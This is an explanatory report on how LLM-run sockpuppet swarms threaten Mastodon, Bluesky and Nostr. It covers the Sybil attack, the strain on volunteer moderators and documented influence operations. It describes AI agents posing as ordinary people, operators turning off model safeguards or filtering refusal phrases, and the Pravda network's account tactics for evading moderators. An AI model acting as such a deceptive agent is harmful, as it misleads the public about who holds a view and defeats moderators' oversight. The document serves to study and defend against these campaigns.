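# Defending decentralized social networks against swarms of accounts run by language models

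## How federated networks work and why false accounts are cheap

No single company or organization runs a decentralized social network. People open accounts on many independent servers, and the servers pass posts to one another through a shared protocol, a published set of rules for formatting and sending messages. Email works the same way, so a Gmail user can write to someone at a university because both mail systems follow the same rules. Mastodon and Bluesky are the best-known examples. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mastodon had about 15 million registered accounts by 2024 and that Bluesky passed 25 million users late that year.

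Mastodon is free software. Anyone can download it and run a server (often called an "instance") on their own domain, and no central authority controls who does (IFTAS, *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain*, 2026). IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety) is a US nonprofit that supports the people who moderate federated social networks. Mastodon servers and servers running several dozen other programs exchange posts through a protocol called ActivityPub. Together these servers make up the fediverse, and each has its own accounts, rules and moderators. Bluesky uses a different protocol, the AT Protocol, and divides the work differently.

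Sockpuppets, accounts that pose as independent people while someone else controls them, are older than any of these networks. Language models have made them much cheaper to run well. One operator can now keep up many accounts that each write in a different voice, answer replies and adjust to what happens around them. A group of such accounts with a shared goal is a swarm. Central platforms such as Facebook have sockpuppets too, but their staff can at least compare every account in one database. The fediverse has no such database, and its moderators are mostly volunteers.

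### A post on Mastodon

Suppose Alice has an account on the server a.example, and Ben, whose account is on b.example, follows her. Mastodon identifies every user by a username and a domain, so her full address is alice@a.example. When she writes a post, her server saves it in its own database, then sends a copy to the inbox of each user the post addresses, a step that O'Reilly's *The ActivityPub Protocol* describes as delivery. An inbox is a web address where a server accepts messages for one of its users. A server usually doesn't receive the post if none of its users follow Alice or are part of the conversation. If Ben reposts it, the post also goes to the servers of his followers.

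Before accepting the post, b.example must check that the message came from Alice's account. The message carries a signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced, and b.example checks it against the public key on Alice's profile. Alice's server, rather than Alice, holds the secret key and signs for her. W3C's *ActivityPub and HTTP Signatures* (2024) calls this a "custodial trust model". (W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, publishes the ActivityPub standard.) A valid signature therefore shows that a.example sent the message on behalf of an account named alice, but not that a person named Alice exists.

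b.example then applies its own rules. Its administrator may have blocked a.example entirely (called defederation) or hidden its posts from users who do not already follow their authors. Otherwise the post appears in Ben's timeline. If he reports it, the moderators of b.example can hide Alice from their own users, but only the people who run a.example can close her account.

Likes take the same route in the other direction. Under the candidate text of the standard (W3C, 2017), a user's server delivers a like to the server that hosts the liked post, which normally adds it to the post's list of likes. This exchange doesn't test whether two likes come from two people, so an operator with fifty accounts can supply fifty likes. If each account is on a different server, each server's moderators see one unremarkable user.

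### A post on Bluesky

The AT Protocol began with a research team inside Twitter that later became a separate company, Bluesky Social. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol's defining aim as reproducing the experience of traditional social media, so that newcomers find the move easy. This aim explains much of the design. People arriving from Twitter expect search to cover everyone and like counts to be complete, which is hard to offer when each server holds only the posts its own users follow.

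Carol's Bluesky account lives on a personal data server, or PDS. Bluesky runs many of these, and anyone else may run one. When she posts, her PDS adds the post to a repository of everything she has published, with a signature that others can check. A service called a relay collects new entries from many PDSs and republishes them as a single stream. An app view indexes the stream, counts likes and assembles the threads and timelines that people see in the app. Labelers also read posts, and they attach tags such as "spam" to accounts or posts. Each user's settings determine whether the app hides the tagged material, puts a warning over it or ignores the tag.

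Carol also has a permanent decentralized identifier (DID) that does not depend on her PDS, so she can move to another host and keep her identity and followers.

This arrangement has an advantage over Mastodon's for anyone hunting false accounts. The operator of an app view can see the whole network's public activity at once, and when Bluesky's staff hide an account from theirs, it disappears for nearly everyone who uses the official app. But this makes moderation dependent on one firm. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), the abstract of a session at a fediverse conference, states that critical moderation functions still rest on infrastructure that Bluesky operates, even as the network around it becomes more decentralized. Account creation is already decentralized. Portal Kombat, a Russian state-sponsored operation, has been registering accounts since November 2026 on PDSs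 that leave registration open and may be unmonitored, according to IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026).

### Bridges and Nostr

A bridge is a service that copies accounts and posts between two protocols. If Carol connects her account to Bridgy Fed, the best-known bridge between Bluesky and the fediverse, the service creates a mirror of it that Mastodon users can follow, republishes her posts there and carries replies back. Mirrored Bluesky accounts all appear in the fediverse under the bridge's domain. A Mastodon administrator who finds false accounts among them can block them one at a time, or block the whole bridge and lose the genuine Bluesky users too. Bridges also weaken registration checks, because an operator who finds it hard to open accounts on one network can open them on the other and reach the same readers. The FediDay abstract lists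 bridging as a source of both new opportunities and new risks, because harmful behaviour crosses bridges along with ordinary posts.

Nostr, a smaller network, has no home servers. A user's identity is a cryptographic key pair, and the public key is the account's name everywhere on the network. The user's app signs each message and sends it to several relays, which forward it to subscribers. These relays do a different job from Bluesky's, and Jeong and colleagues note that none of them has a view of the whole network. Opening an account only requires generating a key pair, which takes a computer a fraction of a second and needs nobody's permission. A relay's operator can reject messages or charge for accepting them, but Nostr has no registration step at which anyone could screen new users.

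### What "no central identity layer" means

Every account on these networks has a unique name, and its messages carry signatures, so an outsider cannot easily post under someone else's name. But the networks have no shared way to check that two accounts belong to two different people.

On the fediverse, one server cannot tell whether the accounts on another belong to different people. A server's owner can create as many accounts as the database will hold without filling in a registration form, and each will have a proper address and a valid key. When posts arrive from alice@a.example and dave@a.example, the administrator of b.example can confirm that both came from a.example but cannot find out anything more. Whatever else the owner of a.example knows about the accounts, such as the email and network addresses used to register them, stays on that server. An honest owner who screens sign-ups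 carelessly leaves other servers in much the same position as a dishonest one. Bluesky's permanent identifiers do not solve this problem, because each identifies an account and one person can have any number of accounts.

Most people who run false accounts don't need their own server, because so many existing servers let strangers sign up. In September 2026 someone began creating accounts in bulk on fediverse servers. The attacker changed approach several times within days and quickly got past each countermeasure, according to IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026). One administrator quoted there had rejected dozens of sign-ups by hand before writing a network rule, which stopped 59 more in about eight hours.

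### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities in a system to gain influence in it. The term and the basic result about it come from *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research. He was writing about peer-to-peer storage systems, which keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that one faulty machine cannot destroy it. This precaution fails if the strangers are all one machine using different names. Readers of a social network likewise assume that separate accounts are separate people when they take forty approving replies as forty opinions.

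In Douceur's model, correct participants follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty participants may do anything their resources allow, including presenting many identities. The question is whether a correct participant can accept all the legitimate identities and none of the counterfeits. Forging someone else's identity is not the concern, because an identity can be as simple as a fingerprint of a public key. The model assumes that messages always arrive within a bounded time and that nobody can flood the network. Douceur chose these conditions to favor the defenders, because an attack that succeeds in them will also succeed in worse ones.

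A participant can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from other participants. Douceur examines the last two sources, assuming there is no trusted authority.

Two strangers can prove directly that they are two only by doing something that one alone could not. A tester might set every identity a computational puzzle with a time limit, require it to store a large quantity of data that cannot be compressed, or accept only replies that arrive within a short window. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass it $\rho$ times and obtain $\rho$ identities (rounded down to a whole number). If the weakest participant uses a cheap phone, an operator with a thousand times its computing power gets a thousand accounts. Harder puzzles do not help, because they exclude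 the phone's owner before they stop the operator.

Even that limit holds only if the tester examines everyone at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve a puzzle, get an account, and use the same computer to solve the next puzzle, creating identities without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the stored data and remove any identity that fails. However, honest participants would have to give up most of their disk space for as long as they remained members.

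Vouching does not stop an attacker who can obtain enough identities. If a participant accepts any newcomer for whom $q$ already accepted identities vouch, an attacker who obtains $q$ identities can use them to vouch for as many others as desired. A group of $q$ faulty participants can do this with one identity each, and a smaller group can do it if it has enough resources to obtain $q$ identities.

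Timing causes trouble here as well, and Douceur's last lemma is the least obvious of the four. Suppose the correct participants, $|C|$ in number, run their tests at different times. An attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest participant divides them into groups of $q$, presents a different identity to each group in turn, and passes each group's test with the same machine. Every one of those identities now has $q$ honest vouchers. The attacker ends with

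$$g = \lfloor |C| / q \rfloor$$

identities. With 10,000 correct participants and a requirement of ten vouchers, one weak attacker becomes a thousand, and nobody honest has done anything wrong.

Without a central authority, a network can keep out false identities only if three conditions hold at once. All participants must have nearly the same resources. They must coordinate to test all identities at the same time. And the number of participants required to vouch for an identity must exceed the number of faulty participants. Douceur concluded that no large system can meet these conditions in practice. The fediverse falls far short of them. People join one at a time, over years, on servers whose administrators do not coordinate sign-ups, and they use everything from old phones to rented data centres.

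Effort used to limit how many human personas one operator could maintain. Douceur's epigraph, from the media scholar Judith Donath, reports the view that people can have as many electronic personas "as one has time and energy to create". People have fairly similar amounts of both, so $\rho$ stayed low for anyone who could not hire a staff of writers. A language model supplies the writing at a price that falls with the price of computing, so the operator's advantage over an ordinary user grows.

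The theorem rules out guaranteed protection against false accounts, but it does not prove that defence is hopeless. It also leaves open how much a false account costs and how it behaves after joining. It assumes that there is no trusted authority, though a system can rely on one implicitly. Douceur's example was a storage system that derived part of each machine's identity from its network address, and so relied on the body that assigns those addresses. Email providers, phone companies and domain registrars play a similar role for social networks today. Douceur warned that such reliance can fail when someone changes the underlying mechanism for unrelated reasons, as a privacy feature in a newer version of the internet's addressing system threatened to do.

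Each of the main defences relaxes a different part of the problem. Registration barriers keep the same setting but aim to make false accounts fewer and harder to create, not to eliminate them. Systems based on trust graphs no longer assume that participants start as strangers. They use existing follows and friendships, on the theory that an attacker can create accounts more easily than gain honest people's trust. Server blocking moves the judgement from accounts to the servers that host them, which are far fewer. Coordination detection admits false accounts and then examines their behaviour. Proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a distinct human, reintroduces one or more authorities and tries to limit how much they learn.

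### Who does the moderating

Somebody has to run each of these defences. The best evidence about who does comes from an annual survey by IFTAS, whose 2026 edition appeared on October 15.

IFTAS recruited respondents through an open call that ran for a month from June. IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) invited people from any platform, from single-user servers to major providers, and promised anonymous processing. IFTAS's *2026 Social Web Operations Survey* (2026) made every question optional and encouraged all members of a moderation team to reply separately. The answers covered more than 420 services with nearly six million accounts, according to IFTAS's (2026) submission on a proposed EU child-safety law. Hof (2026) writes in *Fediverse Report*, a regular review of news from these networks, that this is about a third of all known fediverse accounts.

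A third of the accounts is a lot for a volunteer survey, but the respondents chose to take part, so it is not a random sample. It is hard to know how that biases the results, because exhausted people may be more likely to respond or too tired to do so. The percentages have different bases because respondents skipped different questions. Many of the percentages also count servers rather than accounts, so a server with a dozen accounts weighs as much as one with a hundred thousand. IFTAS also campaigns on behalf of these volunteers and raises money to support them, so it has some interest in finding that they are under strain.

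Of the servers that reported their finances, 65% lose money every month. Hof puts their combined costs at €85,000 a month, against €37,000 in revenue. IFTAS calls the typical deficit modest, and many owners presumably regard the hosting bill as the cost of a hobby. Of the services, 64.8% are informal projects with no legal entity behind them. A server in that position can stay online, but it is unlikely to buy commercial bot detection or hire a moderator.

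Few hire one. Among servers with more than ten accounts, 58% have all-volunteer moderation teams. In the previous year's edition, IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), only half of respondents worked in a team of two or more, and 16.8% of services had moderation around the clock, although a swarm can post at any hour.

The 2025 edition also reported one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, against one for every 1,200 the year before. The two figures may not be comparable, because one of several possible explanations IFTAS offered for the change is that services of different sizes answered. The ratio is much higher if dormant accounts are included. The 184 services in the 2025 survey had 290 moderators and hosted just over seven million accounts, active and dormant, or about 24,000 for each moderator. Dormant accounts create no work on most days, but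 an intruder who takes one over gets an account with a history. Hof reports that in October 2026 the TechHub server had to deal with spam from a large number of compromised accounts, and its staff could not simply ban them all because they belonged to legitimate users.

In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents said they had felt close to burnout over the preceding year because of their community responsibilities, and another 14% were burnt out at the time or had been within the year. Roughly two in five had therefore been burnt out or close to it before anyone asked them to look for swarms. In the 2025 report, one in five moderators had experienced trauma or burnout, unchanged since 2023, but the two editions used different categories, so comparing them does not establish whether burnout is getting worse.

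The 2026 report names automated spam campaigns and generative-AI agents as the primary challenges for moderators. In its list of tools that operators want, disinformation detection rose from seventh place to second, behind spam detection. Of the respondents, 60% would like to hand bot and spam defence to shared services, and 67% want tools that give people they trust on other servers some moderator access. IFTAS is one of the few organizations that could coordinate such help, but at the start of 2026 it had only one full-time staff member, who was unpaid.

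## What counts as a swarm, and what swarms can do

A server needs different defences against spam campaigns and against generative-AI agents. A filter that stops a thousand identical adverts will not stop thirty accounts that chat pleasantly for months and then all take the same side in an argument. People call both "bots", and use the same word for several harmless things.

### Bots, spam, sockpuppets and swarms

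A declared bot is an account that is run by software and discloses this in its profile. Many post weather warnings or copy a newspaper's headlines, and Mastodon lets their owners mark them as automated. An account is still a declared bot even if a language model writes every word, because it doesn't mislead anyone.

A spam account sends unsolicited bulk messages, usually to sell something or to get people to follow a link. Some spammers don't need a false identity because they break into real people's accounts and use those, as happened on the TechHub server in October 2026.

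A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person, and a human can run one without automation. For example, a novelist who praises their own book under three invented names is running three sockpuppets.

Facebook popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. An office of paid staff who post from a script on a schedule is a clear example. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic form as relying on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to push posts into a platform's recommendations.

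A swarm replaces human staff and scripts with agents, which are language models that can operate software and take a series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as one whose agents keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm is a kind of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, but a thousand accounts that send the same scripted reply are not a swarm.

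Other researchers define swarms differently. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, requires only that the agents keep stable identities and act towards a shared goal, so a group could count as a swarm even if it never learned from its failures. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring the degree of each trait instead of classifying a campaign as a swarm or not. This seems more practical, because outsiders can see some traits much more easily than others. For example, a moderator can see that accounts share a goal but can rarely tell whether a person approved their posts.

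### Hard cases

Suppose a Brazilian writes posts in Portuguese and uses a language model to translate them into English. A detector of machine-written text might flag every post, even though they express one person's opinions from one account. Schroeder and colleagues count help with language among the potentially benign uses of personal AI, provided that users disclose it and do not impersonate anyone. The definitions above do not require disclosure here, since an undisclosed translation does not mislead anyone about how many people hold a view.

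Forty activists who paste the same paragraph within an hour are saying what they think, but their identical posts look more suspicious than a competent swarm's would. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in bursts and are hard to tell from malicious coordination. The activists' campaign would no longer be genuine if each of them opened five more accounts, or if an employer were secretly paying them. In the second case, a check for distinct humans would still pass all forty.

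Someone may post about software under one name and about an illness under another. These are honest pseudonyms as long as the owner keeps their uses separate. If the owner uses the second account to agree with the first in an argument, or votes with both in the same poll, the second account becomes a sockpuppet. A rule of one account per person would stop this, but it would also force the owner to either stay silent about the illness or let colleagues know about it.

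An AI assistant that replies to messages for its owner is a declared bot if the profile discloses it. Without disclosure, it misleads readers about whether a human wrote the reply, but the owner still speaks through only one account. The definitions work less well if a thousand people install the same assistant and an advocacy group supplies its instructions, because every account has a real and willing owner but one organization decides what they all say. Measuring coordination and false identity by degree helps here. These accounts would score high on coordination and low on false identity, and a server could decide how much of each to tolerate.

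### Five capabilities, some of them forecasts

In a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder and 21 colleagues list five advances that make swarms useful for influence operations. The article draws on earlier studies instead of reporting a new experiment, and the support for the five advances is uneven.

The article first describes how a single operator could coordinate thousands of personas that react to events on their own and synchronize with a central program from time to time. An investigator looking for a stream of commands would find little. The evidence the article cites that such groups might develop their own norms comes from experiments on populations of language models, not from a real campaign.

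Agents can also map a social network, find receptive communities and tailor their appeals to each one's beliefs and slang. Mapping is easy on Bluesky, where follows are public. Winning a community's trust is harder, and the article has less evidence that agents can do it.

There is better evidence that swarms can mimic people. The article cites research in which people rated machine-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods that humans wrote. If the accounts also have realistic photographs, use local slang and post at irregular hours, they can escape older detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike.

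Self-improvement by swarms is mostly a forecast. The authors write that swarms "may" run millions of small trials, showing different people different versions of a message and spreading whichever draws the most response. They add that this requires sufficient signals. A platform with a billion users supplies plenty of reactions to learn from, but a Mastodon server with three hundred users probably does not.

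The last advance is endurance. Agents can post around the clock, which most volunteer moderation teams cannot match. A swarm could also remain in a community for years and gradually change the community's language and norms, though this change is a prediction.

The paper calls the routes from swarms to democratic harm "conditional claims that may materialize". It describes a narrower set of developments as already happening, including deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of four countries and the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which appears to publish mainly for the web crawlers that feed language models.

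Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested the coordination claim more directly in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, using a simulated Twitter with 50 users, all of them language-model agents. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, and half of them were sympathetic to the campaign. In one setting, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. Each setting ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

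| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity among campaigners' posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity among ordinary users' posts | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
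| Diversity of the campaigners' audience | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

A list of teammates produced nearly as much mutual support as the planning sessions did. An operator could supply such a list in one line of instructions, so coordination appears to take little effort. However, the campaigners' posts resembled one another far more than ordinary users' posts did, so they lacked the varied voices that Schroeder and colleagues describe. The shared candidate and hashtag explain some of this similarity, and a better model or a more careful prompt might remove much of it. The campaign also won more re-shares without reaching a more varied audience, but these last results are weak evidence about people because the audience consisted of language models too.

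### From ChatGPT-written posts to autonomous agents

The first well-studied group of false accounts that used a modern language model was discovered because its operator carelessly let some bots tweet the stock reply ChatGPT gives when it refuses a request. In 2023, that reply often included the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched about seven months of Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand, and 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

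Among the rest, the researchers noticed several accounts that kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news. They searched for every account that linked to any of the three and found 1,140, which they named the fox8 botnet. The accounts used stolen selfies, promoted cryptocurrency and followed one another densely. They also replied to one another about twelve times as often as accounts in a comparison group did.

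Automated tools did badly at detecting the accounts. Botometer, a widely used bot detector, rated nearly all of them as human. A classifier from OpenAI did better on a test set that was half bots and half people, but when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815. They inspected the 250 highest scorers and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the errors came from very short posts, such as "thank you" and "amen", which both scored above the threshold.

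The phrase that exposed fox8 is now a weak clue. An operator can use a simple keyword filter to delete posts that contain it, or avoid refusals by using a freely available model without safeguards. Yang and Menczer predicted both moves. They also suspected that there were many more botnets like fox8, because their method could catch only careless operators. Fox8 barely meets Schroeder and colleagues' definition of a swarm, since fixed rules appeared to decide when each account posted, replied or retweeted, and ChatGPT only wrote the text.

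Three years later, agents were doing the rest of the work as well. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *The New York Times*, September 2026) cites security researchers and US officials, who spoke anonymously. They said groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents from Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents then opened networks of false accounts on platforms such as Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this. The officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

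*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the article, attributes the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. They tagged journalists and politicians, shared popular memes and criticized the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026. The accounts attracted some interest, but the follower count doesn't measure how many followers read the posts or agreed with them.

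The sources described the campaigns as crude. The campaigns clearly had autonomy and coordination, but they may have lacked the adaptation in Schroeder and colleagues' definition, because the sources did not say whether the agents learned from people's reactions. Neither Mastodon nor Bluesky is among the platforms in the report. However, the method does not depend on a large commercial platform, and an agent that can fill in Instagram's registration form can probably fill in a Mastodon server's.

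One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, disputes part of the story. A US official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli election. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the work defensive research. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the *Times* investigation (2026), he said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 worked and their comments were not very successful. He has an obvious interest in making the project sound harmless. If he is right about the purchase, the agents did not have to pass a registration check, because someone else had already passed it.

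### Making posts and reaching readers

A campaign has to produce posts and get them in front of people. It may then try to change those people's minds, or simply to make a view look more popular than it is. Language models have made producing posts much less work. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) opens with Iranian state propagandists who used the language model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor of a Russian state outlet who used it to mass-produce articles. These uses save office work but don't bring in readers.

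The best recent comparison of methods for reaching readers comes from an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned in October 2026. The operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. They also posed as seven invented journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the comments drew few likes, views or replies. The invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers.

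OpenAI grades such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's material spreads beyond the accounts that started it. The Iranian comments scored 2 and the articles scored 4, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operation scored 5, the highest grade OpenAI had given.

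It earned that grade mostly through conventional forgery. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A Polish news site repeated the story, and a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

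So the operation that travelled furthest was the least like a swarm. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, in which stories in real media outlets tend to travel further than posts from false accounts. Borrowed credibility does not always bring a large audience, though. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts promoting an elaborate fake think tank, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) judged that it had reached relatively small audiences. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, gave the likely reason when he told reporters that AI helps operators write and translate but does not solve the problem of distribution (KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, 2024).

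OpenAI's sample leaves out some of the operations that matter most here, because the company can study only operators who use its own models. The campaigns in the *Times* report ran on open-source models. If an operator runs a downloaded model on private hardware, the developer cannot read the prompts or ban the operator. The more autonomous campaigns may do better or worse than the ones OpenAI caught.

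### Persuading people and looking popular

According to the introductory summary of DiResta's article, which appeared in the same week as OpenAI's findings, generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions remain about whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The best-known case from before language models, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the operation in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which such a study could miss, and that relying on human staff limited how fast it could work and learn.

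Language models have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies, but participants in a study have agreed to pay attention. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to persuade people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 comments written by language models. Some comments used only the text of the post. Others used a profile of the post's author, in which a second model had guessed traits such as age, gender and political views from the person's earlier posts. A third group came from a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas.

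The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, and they announced it to users in April. Reddit had removed some of the accounts in the meantime, so the company's systems had caught something that the volunteer moderators had missed. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that their comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that no user had raised the possibility that AI wrote them.

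The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The invented identities, which included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, made matters worse. The researchers replied that the question was important, that they had read each comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have spoiled the test. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the disclosure, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

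The draft is evidence that a model can write an argument that persuades a stranger, but it overstates what a swarm could achieve elsewhere. People come to r/changemyview to have their views challenged, and a delta records only what someone said that day, so it doesn't show whether the change of view lasted. The comparison with human comments was not randomized. The accounts were also not a swarm, since each argued on its own and a researcher approved every comment.

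A swarm can make a view look popular without winning any arguments. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence, and that a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently. This false consensus is the harm that follows most directly from the Sybil attack, but it has the least field evidence. None of the 2026 reports measured whether readers were misled about what other people think.

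Likes and views would be a poor measure of a swarm's influence on a small server. A dozen unpopular comments go unnoticed on Facebook, but if twenty accounts on a Mastodon server are debating whether to block another server, and five of them are sockpuppets, the swarm's operator controls a quarter of the participants without reaching anyone outside the discussion. Suspicion also does damage on a small server, because users who know that swarms exist may start accusing real newcomers of being bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect some swarm operators to welcome exposure for that reason.

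## Influence operations documented on Mastodon and Bluesky

The best-documented influence operation on the fediverse has created thousands of Mastodon accounts since at least September 2025. The accounts republish pro-Russian material, much of it identical to articles on a group of websites called the Pravda network, but they seem to have hardly any readers. Another Russian operation, Matryoshka, reached Bluesky early in 2025 and broke into real people's accounts there a year later. OpenAI has caught a network from China using ChatGPT to write posts for Bluesky. None of these operations is known to have used a swarm of autonomous agents.

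### The Pravda network's Mastodon accounts

*Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), from DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, describes several hundred sites that copy items from Russian news outlets, social media and channels on the messaging app Telegram. The sites translate and republish this material, apparently automatically, and do no reporting of their own. The network, also known as Portal Kombat, has no connection with the Russian newspapers named Pravda ("truth"). Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the sites in February 2024. By early 2025 they covered more than 83 countries and regions. A dashboard that DFRLab launched with CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online manipulation, has tracked more than 3.7 million articles.

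CheckFirst found the Mastodon accounts during Moldova's election campaign in September 2025. It was following a hashtag about the country's president, Maia Sandu, and noticed pro-Russian posts from many Bluesky accounts whose names ended in "ap.brid.gy". Bridgy Fed gives that ending to accounts it mirrors from the fediverse, so the originals were on Mastodon and similar servers.

IFTAS had begun tracking the originals on 15 September. The updates to its *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) give totals of 571 accounts by 25 October, over 750 by 21 November, over 1,400 by 16 January 2026 and 2,500 by 17 April. From late November, the total grew by about twelve accounts a day. The totals include accounts that servers have since closed and leave out any that IFTAS missed, so they do not show how many were active at once. In a comment below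 the advisory, IFTAS estimated that about 40% of the known accounts were still online. In April, it reported that it had wrongly identified 14 of 2,140 accounts.

Most of what is known about how the accounts behave comes from IFTAS and from *Roska Bridge* (Zoé D., 2026), CheckFirst's investigation of the accounts that crossed to Bluesky. An operator registers on a Mastodon server, often with a disposable email address, and fills in a short biography. One read, "Archaeologist who cares about the welfare of amphibians and keeps up with Cooking". The photograph on that profile appears to show a psychotherapist in Colorado, who did not reply when CheckFirst asked her about it. After registration, an account usually stays silent for up to a week, sometimes longer.

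The account then follows a dozen or so others, many on neglected servers. Mastodon delivers posts mainly to servers where the author has followers, so when the operation's accounts follow one another, each server that hosts one of them receives posts from the others. IFTAS says this is deliberate.

The account starts posting, often in the main language of its server, and reposts similar accounts. After about ten days it follows Bridgy Fed's own account, which makes the service mirror it on Bluesky. Some accounts do this earlier, and some follow no other account. On Bluesky the mirror posts in a short burst, sometimes up to 200 times in a day. It usually disappears within a few weeks, presumably because Bluesky's moderators have found it. The original often keeps posting on Mastodon. The operators activate a new batch of accounts every month.

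The posts are copies of items from Pravda sites. On 20 April 2026 the French Pravda site published an item at 10:11, and a mirrored account posted it at 10:13 with the same link to a Telegram channel of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Three days later an item from the Serbian site took seven minutes to appear. Many posts stop in the middle of a sentence, probably because the program that copies them reaches Bluesky's character limit. The accounts never link to Pravda articles, so moderators will not find them by searching for the network's web addresses.

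Over about 40 hours in May 2026, at least twelve accounts posted the same sentence blaming "Ukrainian #Nazis" for a deadly fire in Odessa in 2014. All the accounts that CheckFirst traced in this campaign were on one server, computational.agency, which was unusual. IFTAS's *Suspected Portal Kombat Accounts* puts the whole operation at thousands of accounts on hundreds of servers, so a typical administrator sees only a few of them. Large servers have them too, and CheckFirst's summary of *Roska Bridge* names mastodon.social, which has more than 870,000 users, as one of these.

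CheckFirst wrote to ten administrators and heard back from two. One said that approving every registration by hand had greatly reduced the number of Russian bots, but CheckFirst found about ten dormant accounts on that server. The other had noticed that the bots' operators wait until one convincing applicant gets in, then use that account to invite others. Mastodon's developers and Bluesky did not reply. The Bridgy Fed team, two people working part time, answered within three hours. They knew about the operation and applied blocklists, but said they had "no deep expertise in misinformation".

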